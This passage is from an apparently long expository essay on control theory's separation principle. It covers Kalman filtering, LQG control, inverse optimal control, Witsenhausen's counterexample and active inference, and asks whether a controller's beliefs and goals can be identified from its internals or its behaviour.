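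For example, a thermometer that is almost perfect 99% of the time and off by 20 degrees the other 1% also has an error variance of 4. If the third prediction is 2 and the reading is 23, the true temperature is almost certainly about 3. The Kalman formula, with its gain of 3/7, would give 11. The best estimator for this thermometer is more complicated than a Kalman filter, but the best action is still to remove half of the estimated error.

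### Beliefs as the state of a new problem

A weaker form of the split also applies to many decision problems that are not linear or have other kinds of cost. Russo asks what a controller could store in place of its whole history. If the controller can work out its costs from what it observes, a summary is enough when it meets two conditions: the controller can update it from the latest action and observation alone, and it predicts the next observation as well as the full history would. A recurrent neural network (which carries a set of numbers from each step to the next) approximately meets the second condition if its training rewards good predictions.

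The belief state meets both conditions exactly. Bayes' rule updates it, and the probability of the next observation is an average over the hidden states, weighted by the belief. Expected rewards are averages of the same kind, so the belief state is sufficient even if the controller never observes its rewards. The controller can therefore treat its belief b as the state of a new problem in which nothing is hidden. The best value it can achieve from b satisfies

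V(b) = max_u [ Σ_h b(h) R(h, u) + γ Σ_o P(o | b, u) V(b′) ],

where R(h, u) is the reward for action u in hidden state h, o is the next observation, and b′ is the updated belief. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Choosing an action that reaches this maximum for every belief gives a decision rule, and a filter followed by that rule is an optimal policy for the original problem.

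Acting on the best guess is usually not optimal in such problems, because actions can also produce information. Russo's example is a website that chooses which advertisement to show. Visitors click on a familiar advertisement 55% of the time. The click rate of a new one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so the best guess is 50%. With ten visitors left, a site acting on its best guesses would show only the familiar advertisement and expect 5.5 clicks. It could instead show the new one to the first visitor and keep it only if that visitor clicks. A click would raise the new advertisement's estimated click rate to two thirds, so this plan would average about 6 clicks.

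Control theorists say that an action has a dual effect when it changes both the world and what the controller will learn about it. With a quadratic cost, certainty equivalence, meaning that it is optimal to act on the best guess as if it were certain, holds whenever there is no dual effect, but it can also hold when there is one. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (2026) analyses a case where actions do affect learning. Acting on the best guess can still be optimal in that case, provided that the expected future cost does not depend on the information an action generates. Researchers can check this condition by testing whether a given cost function satisfies a heat equation, the kind of equation that describes how heat spreads.

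In the general case the split is also less symmetrical than in the tank. The filter never depends on the rewards, but the decision rule may depend on how good the sensors are. An agent in the tiger game that is 92% sure which door hides the tiger would gain 1.2 points on average by opening the other door at once. If it hears correctly 85% of the time, listening again first would raise its expected gain for that round above 6 points. If its hearing were useless, it should open the door immediately. The right action differs between the two cases even though the belief is the same. This cannot happen in the LQG problem, because no action changes what the controller will learn.

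### Do the theorems explain beliefs and desires?

Fernando Rosas uses these results to argue that beliefs and desires can be derived instead of assumed. His post *The separation principle: where do beliefs and desires come from?* appears under the date 31 August 2026 in LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* index.

Rosas starts from the problem of finding the policy, from histories to actions, that earns the most reward. This problem is stated without reference to beliefs. The theorems show that a solution can consist of a filter that passes a belief state to a decision rule, and that only the decision rule depends on the reward. Rosas therefore places beliefs in the filter and desires in the decision rule, and concludes that everyday psychology's division of the mind into beliefs and desires is not arbitrary. He compares this to a theorem in information theory, which shows that one team can design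 how a message is compressed and another how it is protected against transmission errors, without coordinating or losing performance.

The argument explains less about desires than about beliefs. Rosas acknowledges that the reward is part of the problem from the start, and that the theorems explain why an agent can keep its desires apart from its beliefs but not why it has desires. He also accepts that they describe only one way to build an optimal agent. Engineers can scramble a controller's internal variables without changing what it does. Whether training tends to produce a neat split is a separate, empirical question.

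The derivation also requires that someone specify the problem independently of the agent. If an observer chooses the environment after seeing the policy, the construction by McGregor and colleagues makes any deterministic policy optimal. The theorems then yield a filter and a decision rule even for a machine that nobody would say has beliefs. The theorems are more informative about a thermostat whose designer specified the objective in advance.

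The belief state is sufficient for optimal behaviour, but it may contain more than an agent needs. Rosas's further inference, that any nearly optimal agent must compute something equally informative, is therefore too strong as stated. Suppose the water in the tank also changes colour, in a way unrelated to temperature or cost. A full belief state would include probabilities for the colour, but an optimal controller could ignore them. A commenter on the post made a similar objection, and Rosas agreed that estimating only what matters for the task would be more efficient. But what matters for the task depends on the goal, so an agent that does this no longer has an estimator designed independently of its goal.

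Rosas also writes that if the reward changes, only the decision rule needs updating, which is correct. He says that if the environment changes, only the filter needs updating. In the tank, that holds for a worse thermometer or stronger draughts, but not for a weaker heater. If the heater and chiller lost half their strength, so that b fell from 1 to 0.5, the best control gain would rise from 0.5 to about 0.59. The filter would need the new value of b for its predictions, but its gain would not change.

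The decision rule therefore contains knowledge about the world as well as desires. A control gain of 0.5 is optimal if the energy penalty is 2u² and the heater is at full strength, but also if the penalty is 3u² and the heater is at half strength. Someone who inspected the controller and found a perfectly separate regulator with a gain of 0.5 could not tell how much its designer cared about saving energy without also knowing what the designer believed about the heater.

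## Reading an estimate and a goal out of a scrambled controller

An engineer who builds a factored controller knows which of its numbers is the estimate and which is the control gain. Someone who inherits a controller without its documentation may not. Imagine a device on a simple water tank, where a, b and c are all 1, that stores a single number z. Each minute it heats the water by u degrees and then updates z using the thermometer reading y:

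u = H z

z_next = F z + G y

In this made-up example, F = −0.1, G = 0.5 and H = −0.6. We can see all the internals, but none of them is labeled.

A larger controller stores several numbers, and each may mix several estimates, such as the temperature plus twice the water level. Zheng, Tang and Li (2021) point out in *Analysis of the Optimization Landscape of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control* that this mixing changes neither a controller's behaviour nor its cost. They also prove that optimal controllers without redundant variables are all the same controller in different coordinates. Training that rewards only low cost therefore does not favour controllers that store unmixed estimates.

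### Solving for the estimator

To look for an estimator, suppose that z is a disguised estimate, so that z = T x̂ for some invertible matrix T. With only one stored number, T is just a change of units. A factored controller that acts before it uses the current reading follows the rules

u = −L x̂

x̂_next = A x̂ + B u + K (y − C x̂),

where K is the filter gain, L is the control gain, and capital A, B and C are the matrix versions of a, b and c. Substituting the first rule into the second gives x̂_next = (A − BL − KC) x̂ + K y. This matches the unlabelled controller if

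K = T⁻¹G, L = −HT, and TA − FT + TBHT − GC = 0.

The last equation is quadratic in T, so it can have more than one solution. For the tank it becomes 0.6T² − 1.1T + 0.5 = 0, and both T = 1 and T = 5/6 solve it. If T is 1, z is itself the estimate, the filter gain is 0.5 and the control gain is 0.6. If T is 5/6, the estimate is 1.2 times z, the filter gain is 0.6 and the control gain is 0.5. Starting from z = 0, three readings give:

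| Reading | New z | Next action | Estimate if T = 1 | Estimate if T = 5/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | −2.4 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 2.1 | −1.26 | 2.1 | 2.52 |
| −1 | −0.71 | 0.43 | −0.71 | −0.85 |

Swapping the two gains doesn't change the actions, because the actions depend only on the sum and the product of the gains. F is 1 minus the sum, and G times H is minus the product.

### Two engineers, one controller

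The gains also reveal something about costs and noise. In a tank that runs for a long time, the regulator's equations settle at S = q/L and L = S/(r + S). Combining them, and doing the same for the filter, gives

q/r = L² ÷ (1 − L) and W/V = K² ÷ (1 − K).

Two hypothetical engineers, Ingrid and Omar, each design the best controller for the tank. Both think the draughts have a variance of 1, and both penalize being x degrees off target by x². They disagree about the thermometer and about how heavily to penalize energy use.

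| | Ingrid | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Believed variance of the thermometer's error (V) | 2 | 1.11 |
| Penalty for heating or chilling by u degrees | 1.11u² | 2u² |
| Noise ratio W/V | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Cost ratio q/r | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Filter gain K | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Control gain L | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Omar trusts the thermometer more than Ingrid does and cares more about saving energy, but they build devices that differ only in the units used to store the estimate. April and Autumn, the two billionaires, were hard to tell apart because an observer saw only their donations. Here the observer sees the whole mechanism and still cannot tell whose beliefs and preferences went into it.

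The exact swap comes from a correspondence between filtering and control that engineers call duality. *On Kalman-Bucy filters, linear quadratic control and active inference* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2022) gives both sets of equations in continuous time. The equation for the filter's variance P has the same form as the one for the regulator's future cost S, with draught variance in place of the penalty for temperature errors and thermometer variance in place of the penalty for energy. The two equations run in opposite directions in time.

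Once both have settled, the direction of time no longer distinguishes them. Any optimal controller with fixed gains for a one-variable plant like the tank therefore has a second reading, in which the values of b²q/r and c²W/V are exchanged. The two readings coincide only if those values are equal. With more variables, there can be more than two readings, and they need not differ by a simple exchange of values.

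### Kalman's inverse problem

After finding a control gain, we still have to find the costs behind it, a problem Kalman posed in 1964 in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* For the tank, every gain between 0 and 1 is optimal for exactly one ratio q/r. A gain of 1.2 also brings the temperature under control, but no penalties on x² and u² make it optimal. When the water is 10 degrees too warm, this gain chills it by 12 degrees, although chilling it by 10 would use less energy and leave no error.

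This restriction disappears if the quadratic cost can include products of state and action. Any gain is then optimal for some such cost, a point that Hartley and Maciejowski (2011), in *Designing MPC controllers by reverse-engineering existing LTI controllers*, credit to Kreindler and Jameson (1972). For instance, a penalty of (u + 1.2x)² is zero exactly when the controller uses a gain of 1.2. Such a penalty is the control-engineering equivalent of a utility that awards a point for doing what the policy dictates.

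Even without such products, a gain may not determine the costs. Doubling every penalty never changes the best action, so an observer can recover only ratios. If two connected tanks share one heater, the control gain has two numbers, but a quadratic cost on the two temperatures has three, one for the square of each temperature and one for the product of the two, so many costs lead to the same gain. *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (2023) describes recovering state costs from optimal behaviour as ill-posed in general.

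Extra structure can help. *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Tracking with Unknown Target States* (2024) gives conditions under which sufficiently varied data reveal both the costs and the target, up to unavoidable ambiguities. These include the overall scale of the costs and the target value of anything that does not affect the costs. For example, if the colour of the water does not matter, no data can reveal a target colour. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) studies controllers that make a new short-range plan at every step. Their behaviour may fit one objective, a finite list of objectives or a continuum, and an observer can compute the whole list when it is finite.

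### How many ways a controller divides

Each solution for T corresponds to a way of dividing the system's recovery speeds between the regulator and the filter. In the tank, one component of a disturbance shrinks to 0.4 of its size every minute and another to 0.5. Engineers call these fractions the closed-loop eigenvalues, or poles. In Ingrid's design, the regulator leaves 0.4 of the estimated temperature error each minute, and the filter leaves 0.5 of its estimation error. Omar's design swaps the two fractions.

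A plant with n variables and a controller with n stored numbers together have 2n eigenvalues. An observer assigns n of them to control and the other n to estimation, then solves for T. Eigenvalues that describe oscillations come in pairs, and the observer must assign both eigenvalues in a pair to the same group.

Hartley and Maciejowski trace this method to work by Bender and Fowell in 1985. Friedland and colleagues proved in 1993 that a factored controller behaves the same however its designer distributes the eigenvalues. Bender replied in *Comments on "On a property of compensators designed by the separation principle"* (1994) that engineers already had a technique for computing the gains for every distribution. Alazard and Apkarian extended the method in *Exact observer-based structures for arbitrary compensators* (1999) to controllers that store more or fewer numbers than the plant has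 variables.

If a controller has more state variables than the system it controls, the extra ones can form a separate filter, called a Youla parameter, that feeds prediction errors into the action. Hartley and Maciejowski explain that if it has fewer, the engineer has to add variables to complete the estimator and can choose some of their properties freely, because those properties do not affect the controller's output.

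The number of possible divisions grows quickly with the number of eigenvalues. In the lecture course *Synthèse de correcteur*, Alazard (2011) estimates the wind around a flexible aircraft by rewriting its flight controller as an estimator and a gain. This requires choosing 12 of 24 eigenvalues for control. There would be about 2.7 million choices if all 24 were real and distinct, and 924 if they formed 12 oscillating pairs.

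Under Alazard's rules of thumb, the eigenvalues closest to the plant's own go to control, and fast ones go to the estimator. The tank's own eigenvalue is 1, because its temperature errors persist without a controller. Since 0.5 is closer to 1 than 0.4 is, 0.5 goes to control and 0.4 to the estimator, which is Omar's design. The rules lead to small control gains and a quick estimator, which are useful to an engineer, but someone following them would attribute the device to Omar even if Ingrid had built it.

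Some controllers have no such reading. If G were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the equation for T would have no real solution. The device would still control the temperature, and disturbances would oscillate as they died away. But every optimal LQG controller has a factored form, so this one would not be optimal for the tank under any quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. Because the search can fail, it is more informative than the as-if constructions that fit any deterministic policy.

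Finding a factored form is still weak evidence about how a controller was produced. Alazard and Apkarian apply their method to controllers designed by H-infinity methods, which limit the worst-case effect of disturbances instead of minimizing an average cost. The rewritten controllers contain an explicit estimator and gain, even though the original designs did not start from those parts.

### Editing the wrong part

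The choice between readings matters when someone changes the controller. Suppose Omar built the device, energy then becomes six times as expensive, and a technician retunes it believing that Ingrid built it. The technician keeps the filter gain at 0.5 and lowers the control gain from 0.6 to 0.32. This produces exactly the controller Omar would have designed if the price of energy had stayed the same and the thermometer's error variance had become six times as large. The technician meant to change the controller's goal but, in Omar's design, changed only its beliefs.

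Engineers face milder versions of this problem. Hartley and Maciejowski rewrite existing controllers in a factored form so that they can add limits, such as a maximum force for a spacecraft's thrusters. The new controller behaves like the old one until it reaches a limit, after which the choice of factored form can affect performance. Bender also warned that the distribution of eigenvalues can affect a system's behaviour in important ways.

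A factored form can help even if nobody knows whether it matches the original design. Alazard took two controllers for a simplified rocket launcher and blended one into the other over five seconds. The controller failed to stabilize the launcher between 0.1 and 4.6 seconds when he blended the numbers in their original form. Every blend kept the launcher stable once he rewrote each controller as an estimator and a gain before blending.

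### Evidence that breaks the tie

An observer can choose between Ingrid and Omar by assuming that the builder's beliefs about noise were calibrated, meaning that they matched the real noise. If measurements show that the draughts have a variance of 1 and the thermometer's error a variance of 2, Ingrid built the device. The observer could also record the true temperature whenever z is 4. Under the same assumption, that temperature would average 4 degrees above target if Ingrid built the device and 4.8 if Omar did. But an overconfident Omar might have installed the controller with a worse thermometer than he thought he had, and the observer would then wrongly conclude that Ingrid built it.

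Studies of human movement often rely on this assumption. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* (Straub and Rothkopf, 2022) reanalysed an experiment in which three people used a mouse to follow a randomly moving blob on a screen. The blob had six widths, some harder to see than others. The paper modelled each person as an LQG controller and inferred the noise in their vision, the variability of their movements and how much they disliked effort. The model also allowed for false beliefs about the blob. Two of the three people moved as if the blob's velocity persisted from moment to moment, although it did not.

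The model assumed that people judged their own eyesight correctly, because it calculated the filter gain from the same visual noise that disturbed their estimates. It also assumed that the penalty on effort was the same at every blob width. A conventional test, in which people judged the blob's position without tracking it, provided a check on the model's estimates of visual noise. In the five clearer conditions, those estimates were on average 2.39 times the test's, compared with 3.46 times for a model that included only the filter. In the faintest condition, the ratios were 4.40 and 5.87. Modelling effort therefore reduced the discrepancy but did not remove it. Straub and Rothkopf suggest that people may have given up following the faintest blob even when they could see it, which would violate the assumption of a constant penalty on effort.

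Leaving sensory noise out of a model can make uncertainty look like a preference. In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) simulated an agent that had to reach a target in a room where it could locate itself better near a light. The agent went towards the light first and then to the target, although it had no preference for light. A method without a model of the agent's senses inferred a preference for the lit side of the room. Straub and colleagues' method correctly inferred that the agent's vision was uncertain and that it had almost no preference for light. The test was favourable, because the agent's beliefs about its senses were calibrated and the method assumed the right kind of model. Straub and colleagues warn that ambiguous solutions become a more fundamental problem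 as the number of unknown parameters grows.

Watching how the gains change can replace the assumption of calibration. The next table shows the closed-loop eigenvalues after the builder adjusts the device to a new situation:

| Change | If Ingrid built it | If Omar built it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.4 and 0.5 |
| Energy becomes six times as expensive | 0.5 and 0.68 | 0.4 and 0.75 |
| Thermometer's error variance becomes six times as large | 0.4 and 0.75 | 0.5 and 0.68 |

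A change in the price of energy doesn't affect the filter's eigenvalue, so the eigenvalue that stays the same after a price change is the filter's. If the thermometer changes instead, the one that stays the same is the regulator's. But the observer has to know which change prompted the adjustment, because Ingrid's response to expensive energy produces the same device as Omar's response to a bad thermometer.

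A controller that stores its own uncertainty provides another kind of evidence. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) proves that, in its setting, an agent's uncertainty after a single update determines the noise variance the agent must have used. For example, if a Kalman filter's variance falls from 12 to 3 after one temperature reading, the assumed variance of the thermometer's error is 1 ÷ (1/3 − 1/12) = 4. A filter that is still settling can also be recognized by its changing gain, because the control gain in a long-running task stays constant.

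The device on the tank stores no variance, and F, G and H never change. If it keeps running unaltered, there will be no retuning to observe when the thermometer is replaced or the energy price changes. Only the history of its design could then show whether Ingrid or Omar built it.

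## When the best estimate depends on the goal

The clean split in the water tank depended on several conditions. The controller's actions did not affect the accuracy of its estimates, a single controller made every decision, its memory was large enough and free of noise, and its goal was to minimize an average of squared errors. When one of these conditions does not hold, the split can fail in two ways.

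The milder failure affects only the decision rule. If costs add up over time, an agent with perfect memory and a correct model can still compute its belief state by Bayes' rule, without using its goal, and then choose the best action for that belief. But it can no longer find that action by reducing the belief to one best estimate and multiplying it by a fixed gain. The more serious failure affects the estimator. When memory or information is limited, the best way to form an estimate can depend on the agent's goal.

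### Actions that change what the controller learns

Suppose a robot has to get through a doorway but is unsure of its position. The direct route is 10 metres long and has a 30% risk of hitting the door frame. A detour past a landmark adds 4 metres but lets the robot locate itself, which cuts the risk to 2%. If a collision is as bad as 50 extra metres, the expected loss is 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 25 metres for the direct route and 14 + 0.02 × 50 = 15 metres for the detour. If a collision is only as bad as 10 extra metres, the expected losses are 13 and 14.2 metres, and the robot should go straight to the door.

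A robot with a high collision penalty therefore arrives with a more accurate estimate of its position, which is another example of the dual effect. Two robots with different penalties would still agree about their position if they had taken the same route and seen the same things. However, the decision rule now has to take into account the robot's uncertainty as well as its best guess. A robot that knew its exact position should skip the landmark, even if a less certain robot with the same best guess should make the detour.

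Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations*, studied a small change to the LQG problem that creates a dual effect. The action u affects the sensitivity of the sensor, so the reading is

y = (c₀ + c₁u) x + v.

These observations are bilinear because the reading contains the product of the action and the state. A Kalman filter still gives the exact belief state, since the controller can calculate the sensitivity from the action it took. But the variance of the estimate now depends on the action, unlike in the tank.

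One of their examples lasts two steps. The state starts with a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 2, and each step multiplies it by 0.9 and adds the action. The sensor's error has a variance of 0.09, and the penalties are x² and u². An ordinary LQG controller would choose a first action of −0.053. Suppose the sensitivity is 0.126 + 2.405u. Then that action reduces the sensitivity to zero, and the reading is pure noise:

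| First action | Sensitivity | Variance of the initial state after the reading | Expected cost, without terms the action cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.053 (LQG) | 0 | 2 | 0.65 |
| 0.143 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| −0.248 | −0.47 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

The LQG action is a local maximum of the cost, so a small change in either direction would lower the cost. The other two actions are equally good, and neither is a fixed multiple of the estimate.

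If c₀ is zero, the sensor works only while the controller acts. A controller that starts with an estimate of zero then never acts, so it learns nothing and its estimate stays at zero. Sattar and colleagues also simulated a moving object whose position sensor gave a stronger signal when the controller pushed harder. As the pushes weakened towards the end of the run, the filter lost track of the object. In the two-step example, however, the ordinary design performs about as well as the best controller when its preferred action is far from the one that stops the sensor working.

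### Two controllers with different information

In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen published a problem with linear equations, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise in which the best controllers are not linear. It has two stages:

x₁ = x₀ + u₁

y = x₁ + v

x₂ = x₁ − u₂

The first controller sees the starting state x₀ exactly, and moving it by u₁ incurs a penalty of k²u₁². The second controller can act without penalty, but it sees only the noisy reading y. The pair then incurs a penalty of x₂², where x₂ is the remaining state. In the standard test case, x₀ has a standard deviation of 5, the noise v has a variance of 1, and k is 0.2.

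If the second controller knew x₀, the pair could reduce the cost to zero by having the first do nothing and the second subtract x₀. Without that knowledge, linear strategies do badly. The first controller can leave about 96% of x₀ in place, so that the second controller's estimation error accounts for almost all the cost. Or it can remove about 96% of x₀ and incur the cost of that effort. The total cost is 0.96 either way.

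A nonlinear strategy can do much better by using the state as a message. The first controller moves x₀ to 5 if it is positive and to −5 if it is negative. The second then only has to tell 5 from −5, which is easy with a noise variance of 1. Using more levels means that the first controller doesn't have to move the state as far. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, compare the costs of these strategies, including a seven-level one from earlier work:

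| Strategy | Cost of moving x₀ | Cost of what is left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| Two levels, at ±5 | 0.404 | Almost 0 | 0.404 |
| Seven slightly sloped levels, near 0, ±6.5, ±13.2 and ±19.9 | 0.132 | 0.035 | 0.167 |

Whatever the first controller does, the second should subtract its best estimate of x₁, which is the average of the possible values weighted by their probability given y. Computing that average requires the first controller's strategy, and the best strategy depends on how heavily moving the state is penalized. So although the second controller looks like a pure estimator, its estimate depends on the goal.

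Suppose the reading is 4. With the seven-level strategy, the state is very probably on the level near 6.5, and the best estimate is about 6.4. If k rises from 0.2 to 2, the penalty for moving the state becomes so large that the first controller should leave it almost untouched, and the best estimate is about 3.8. Only this penalty has changed; the reading, the noise and the distribution of x₀ are the same in both cases. Both estimates apply Bayes' rule correctly, and neither requires a false supposition, whereas value-laden filtering can.

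The two controllers could also be a single agent that forgets x₀ between its two actions. An agent with perfect memory would not need to leave itself a message in the state of the world.

Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, proved exactly when linear strategies are best. If x₀ has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, they are best for any k. If the standard deviation is 5, they are best only when k is at least about 1.98. Below the boundary, the first controller's best strategy is so irregular that no finite formula built from algebra, exponentials and logarithms can express it. Good approximations still exist, such as the seven-level strategy.

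The advantage of nonlinear strategies does not depend on the noise following a bell curve either. In *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, Grover and Sahai (2010) studied versions with bounded noise and versions in which an adversary chooses the disturbance. In both, strategies that move the state to fixed levels can beat linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor.

### Noise inside the controller

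The stored estimate in the tank changed only when the controller updated it. In a brain or an analogue circuit, the stored number may also fluctuate by itself. To model this, let the controller act on its stored estimate x̂ and then update it with an additional random term η:

x̂_next = x̂ + u + K(y − x̂) + η

As before, the draughts have a variance of 1 and the thermometer's error has a variance of 4. If the internal noise η also has a variance of 1, the gains with the lowest long-run cost are:

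| Penalty for heating or chilling by u degrees | Filter gain K without internal noise | K with internal noise | Control gain L without internal noise | L with internal noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2u² | 0.39 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 12u² | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

With internal noise, making energy six times as expensive lowers the best filter gain from 0.91 to 0.74.

A high filter gain makes the stored number respond strongly to each reading, so the noise added in storage is smaller relative to the signal. A low control gain then scales the number back down when the controller acts. In the same way, recording music loudly on a tape that hisses and turning the volume down on playback makes the hiss quieter relative to the music. How far to raise one gain and lower the other depends on the costs.

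The stored number is then no longer the best estimate of the temperature. When it is 10, the water is on average about 4.2 degrees too warm under the lower energy price and about 5.6 under the higher one. Someone reading the memory would need to know the controller's costs to convert the number into a temperature. A designer could instead set the filter gain to 0.5, which makes the stored number as accurate as possible, and keep the usual control gain. At the lower price, that design would cost 6.0 per minute, compared with 4.95 for the best pair of gains.

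Damiani, Anzai and colleagues found in *Stochastic Optimal Control and Estimation with Multiplicative and Internal Noise* (2024) that internal noise alone is enough to make the two gains depend on each other. They corrected a widely used algorithm by the neuroscientist Emanuel Todorov, which extends the LQG model to the kinds of noise found in biological movement. His derivation assumed that the true state equals the stored estimate on average, which is false when the memory is noisy. In a simulated reaching task where internal noise made up 10% of the total, optimizing both gains together without this assumption reduced the cost function by up to 90%.

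Internal noise also makes it harder to infer preferences from behaviour. *Inferring Beliefs and Control Parameters from Continuous Behavior* (2026) reports that people tracking a target used lower control gains when the target was harder to see, whereas an LQG controller would keep its gain the same. The paper attributes the change to a rise in both sensory and internal noise, with no change in preferences. Another possible explanation, which Straub and Rothkopf suggested for their own tracking data, is that people cared less about following a faint target.

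### Controllers that are too small

A controller may also have too little memory to store everything useful to it, and its loss function can then determine which quantity it estimates. Suppose a controller measures the temperatures of two tanks but can store only one number, a weighted sum of the two, until it acts on both. The temperatures are independent, with a variance of 4 for the first and 1 for the second. If the loss function weights errors in the two tanks equally, the controller should remember the first temperature, because forgetting the second adds only 1 to the expected loss. If errors in the second tank are weighted ten times as heavily, the controller should remember the second, because forgetting it would add 10 and forgetting the first only 4.

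David Hyland and Dennis Bernstein worked out the general theory in 1984. For a controller with fewer variables than the plant, they replaced the separate filter and regulator equations with four that the engineer must solve together. All four contain a matrix called the optimal projection, which specifies the combinations of variables that the controller tracks. This matrix depends on both the noise and the objective. If the controller has as many variables as the plant, the projection discards nothing and the four equations reduce to the original two.

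A similar coupling occurs when two opponents control the same system and each has private measurements. A player's estimate should account for the other's likely actions, which depend on the other's estimate, which depends on the first player's actions, and so on without end. *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* (Guan, Shames and Summers, 2026) avoids this regress by limiting how much each player can store and how far it reasons about the other. Even then, the best filters depend on the control gains, and the best gains may depend on the filters, so the paper's algorithm alternates between the two until they are consistent. If the penalty on one player's actions becomes prohibitively large, that player stops acting, and the other can go back to the ordinary LQG design.

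### Avoiding bad outcomes

The tank's controller minimized its average cost. A risk-sensitive controller gives extra weight to bad outcomes, for example by minimizing the average of exp(θ × total cost ÷ 2), where a larger θ means greater caution. This extra weight changes the estimator even if the controller has a perfect memory.

After the first reading in the tank, the ordinary belief had a mean of 6 degrees and a variance of 3. The controller incurs the penalty x² for that minute but never observes it. If costs were only summed, this past cost would not affect the choice of future actions. The exponential turns the sum into a product, so a future cost matters more in cases where the past cost was high. The risk-sensitive filter therefore multiplies the probability of each temperature by exp(θx²/2) before predicting the next minute. If θ is 0.05, the mean rises to 7.1 and the variance to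 3.5. If the penalty doubles to 2x², the mean rises to 8.6 and the variance to 4.3. The estimate that guides the controller rises with the penalty, even though the evidence about the temperature is the same.

An agent could instead use ordinary beliefs about both the temperature and its total cost so far, and update them with Bayes' rule. But its preferences define that cost, so they would still determine part of what it had to estimate.

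### Goals written as expectations

All these designs started from an estimator and a decision rule, even if the engineer had to choose them together. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, starts from a single process, which reduces the mismatch between what an agent expects to sense and what it actually senses. The agent can do this through perception, by revising its expectations, or through action, by changing the world. Its goals are among those expectations. For example, an agent that needs to be warm expects to be warm, and acts until it is.

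A simplified version with one variable shows how goals affect the estimate. Let y be the reading, μ the agent's estimate and g the value it aims for. The agent chooses μ to minimize

F = ½ [π_y (y − μ)² + π_g (μ − g)²],

where the weights π_y and π_g measure how much the reading and the goal count. The minimum is at

μ = (π_y y + π_g g) ÷ (π_y + π_g).

If the reading is 10, the goal is 0 and both weights are 1, the estimate is 5. The agent then acts to close the gap between the reading and the estimate. If the goal's weight rises to 4, the estimate falls to 2 and the gap widens. The estimate would also fall to 2 if the goal's weight stayed at 1 and the reading's weight fell to a quarter. An observer who saw only the estimate could not tell whether the agent wanted the goal more or trusted its sensor less.

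In *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) compared this approach with LQG control in a simulation. An agent has to bring a 1-kilogram block, which slides on a frictionless surface, to rest at a target position. They ran five agents of each kind, with random starting positions and speeds.

The LQG agents estimated the block's motion accurately and brought it to the target. The active inference agents had a false model in which an imaginary spring pulled the block to the target and an imaginary damper slowed it down. Their estimates of position and speed were very inaccurate, but they also brought the block to the target. They expected the block to move as if the spring were real, so they pushed it to make it move that way.

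Baltieri and Buckley then added an external force that neither kind of agent had in its model. The LQG agents' estimates became wrong, and the agents slowed the block down but didn't stop it from drifting away from the target. The active inference agents cancelled the force and held the block in place.

They succeeded because of integral control, in which the error determines how fast the action changes, so the action keeps growing as long as an error remains. Suppose an unknown source warms the tank by one degree a minute. The LQG controller, which removes half of the error it estimates, would settle with the water about 3.6 degrees too warm while estimating that it was only 2 degrees too warm. An integral controller would keep increasing the cooling until the average error was zero.

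The comparison is weaker evidence against a separate estimator than it first appears, because LQG theory assumes that the controller knows every force on the system, and the simulation broke that assumption. An engineer who expected an unknown force would add it to the model as a hidden variable. A Kalman filter could then estimate the force, and a separate regulator could cancel it. The simulation does show that an agent can control a system well while its estimates are badly wrong. Anyone who took those estimates as the agent's belief about where the block was would be misled.

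In Baltieri and Buckley's account, the agent acts because its estimates are inaccurate. Active inference also allows accurate estimates, but an agent whose expectations match its sensations perfectly has no mismatch to reduce, so it does nothing.

Defenders of the everyday division between beliefs and desires reply that active inference models still have separate terms for the two. A typical model has one table for how hidden states produce observations, another for how actions change those states, and a third for the observations the agent prefers. The third table is written in probabilities, but their logarithms act as utilities. If "dry" has a probability of 0.9 and "wet" has a probability of 0.1, being dry is worth ln 9, or about 2.2 units, more than being wet. A programmer can change the numbers in this table without changing the agent's model of the weather.

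This reply works for models with a separate table of preferences, but only partly for the sliding block. Moving the imaginary spring's anchor point would give the agent a new target without changing the accuracy it assigns to its sensors. But the spring is also part of the agent's model of how the block moves, and that part is false. If someone corrected the model by deleting the spring, the agent would no longer return the block to the target.

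## When the worth of a prize depends on the state of the world

We can use a bet on AI alignment research to distinguish between April and Autumn, the two billionaires, only if each woman values a dollar equally whether or not the research works. April gives the research a 10% chance of working and Autumn gives it 0.001%. If Autumn thought a dollar would do about 11,000 times as much good in a world where the research works as in one where it doesn't, she would pay as much as April for a ticket on its success.

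Economists call a utility like Autumn's state-dependent, because the worth of a prize depends on the state of the world. They routinely use such utilities in insurance theory, where money may matter more or less to someone who has fallen ill. State-dependence makes it harder for an observer to infer beliefs from choices.

### One set of choices, many probabilities

If the worth of a prize x can vary with the state s, the expected utility of an act f is

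Σ_s p(s) × u(s, f(s)).

Probability and utility enter this sum only through their product. Take any other distribution q that gives a positive probability to the same states as p, and define a new utility

v(s, x) = u(s, x) × p(s) ÷ q(s).

Then q(s) × v(s, x) equals p(s) × u(s, x) in every state. Every act has the same expected utility under both descriptions, so no choice between acts can be evidence for one description over the other.

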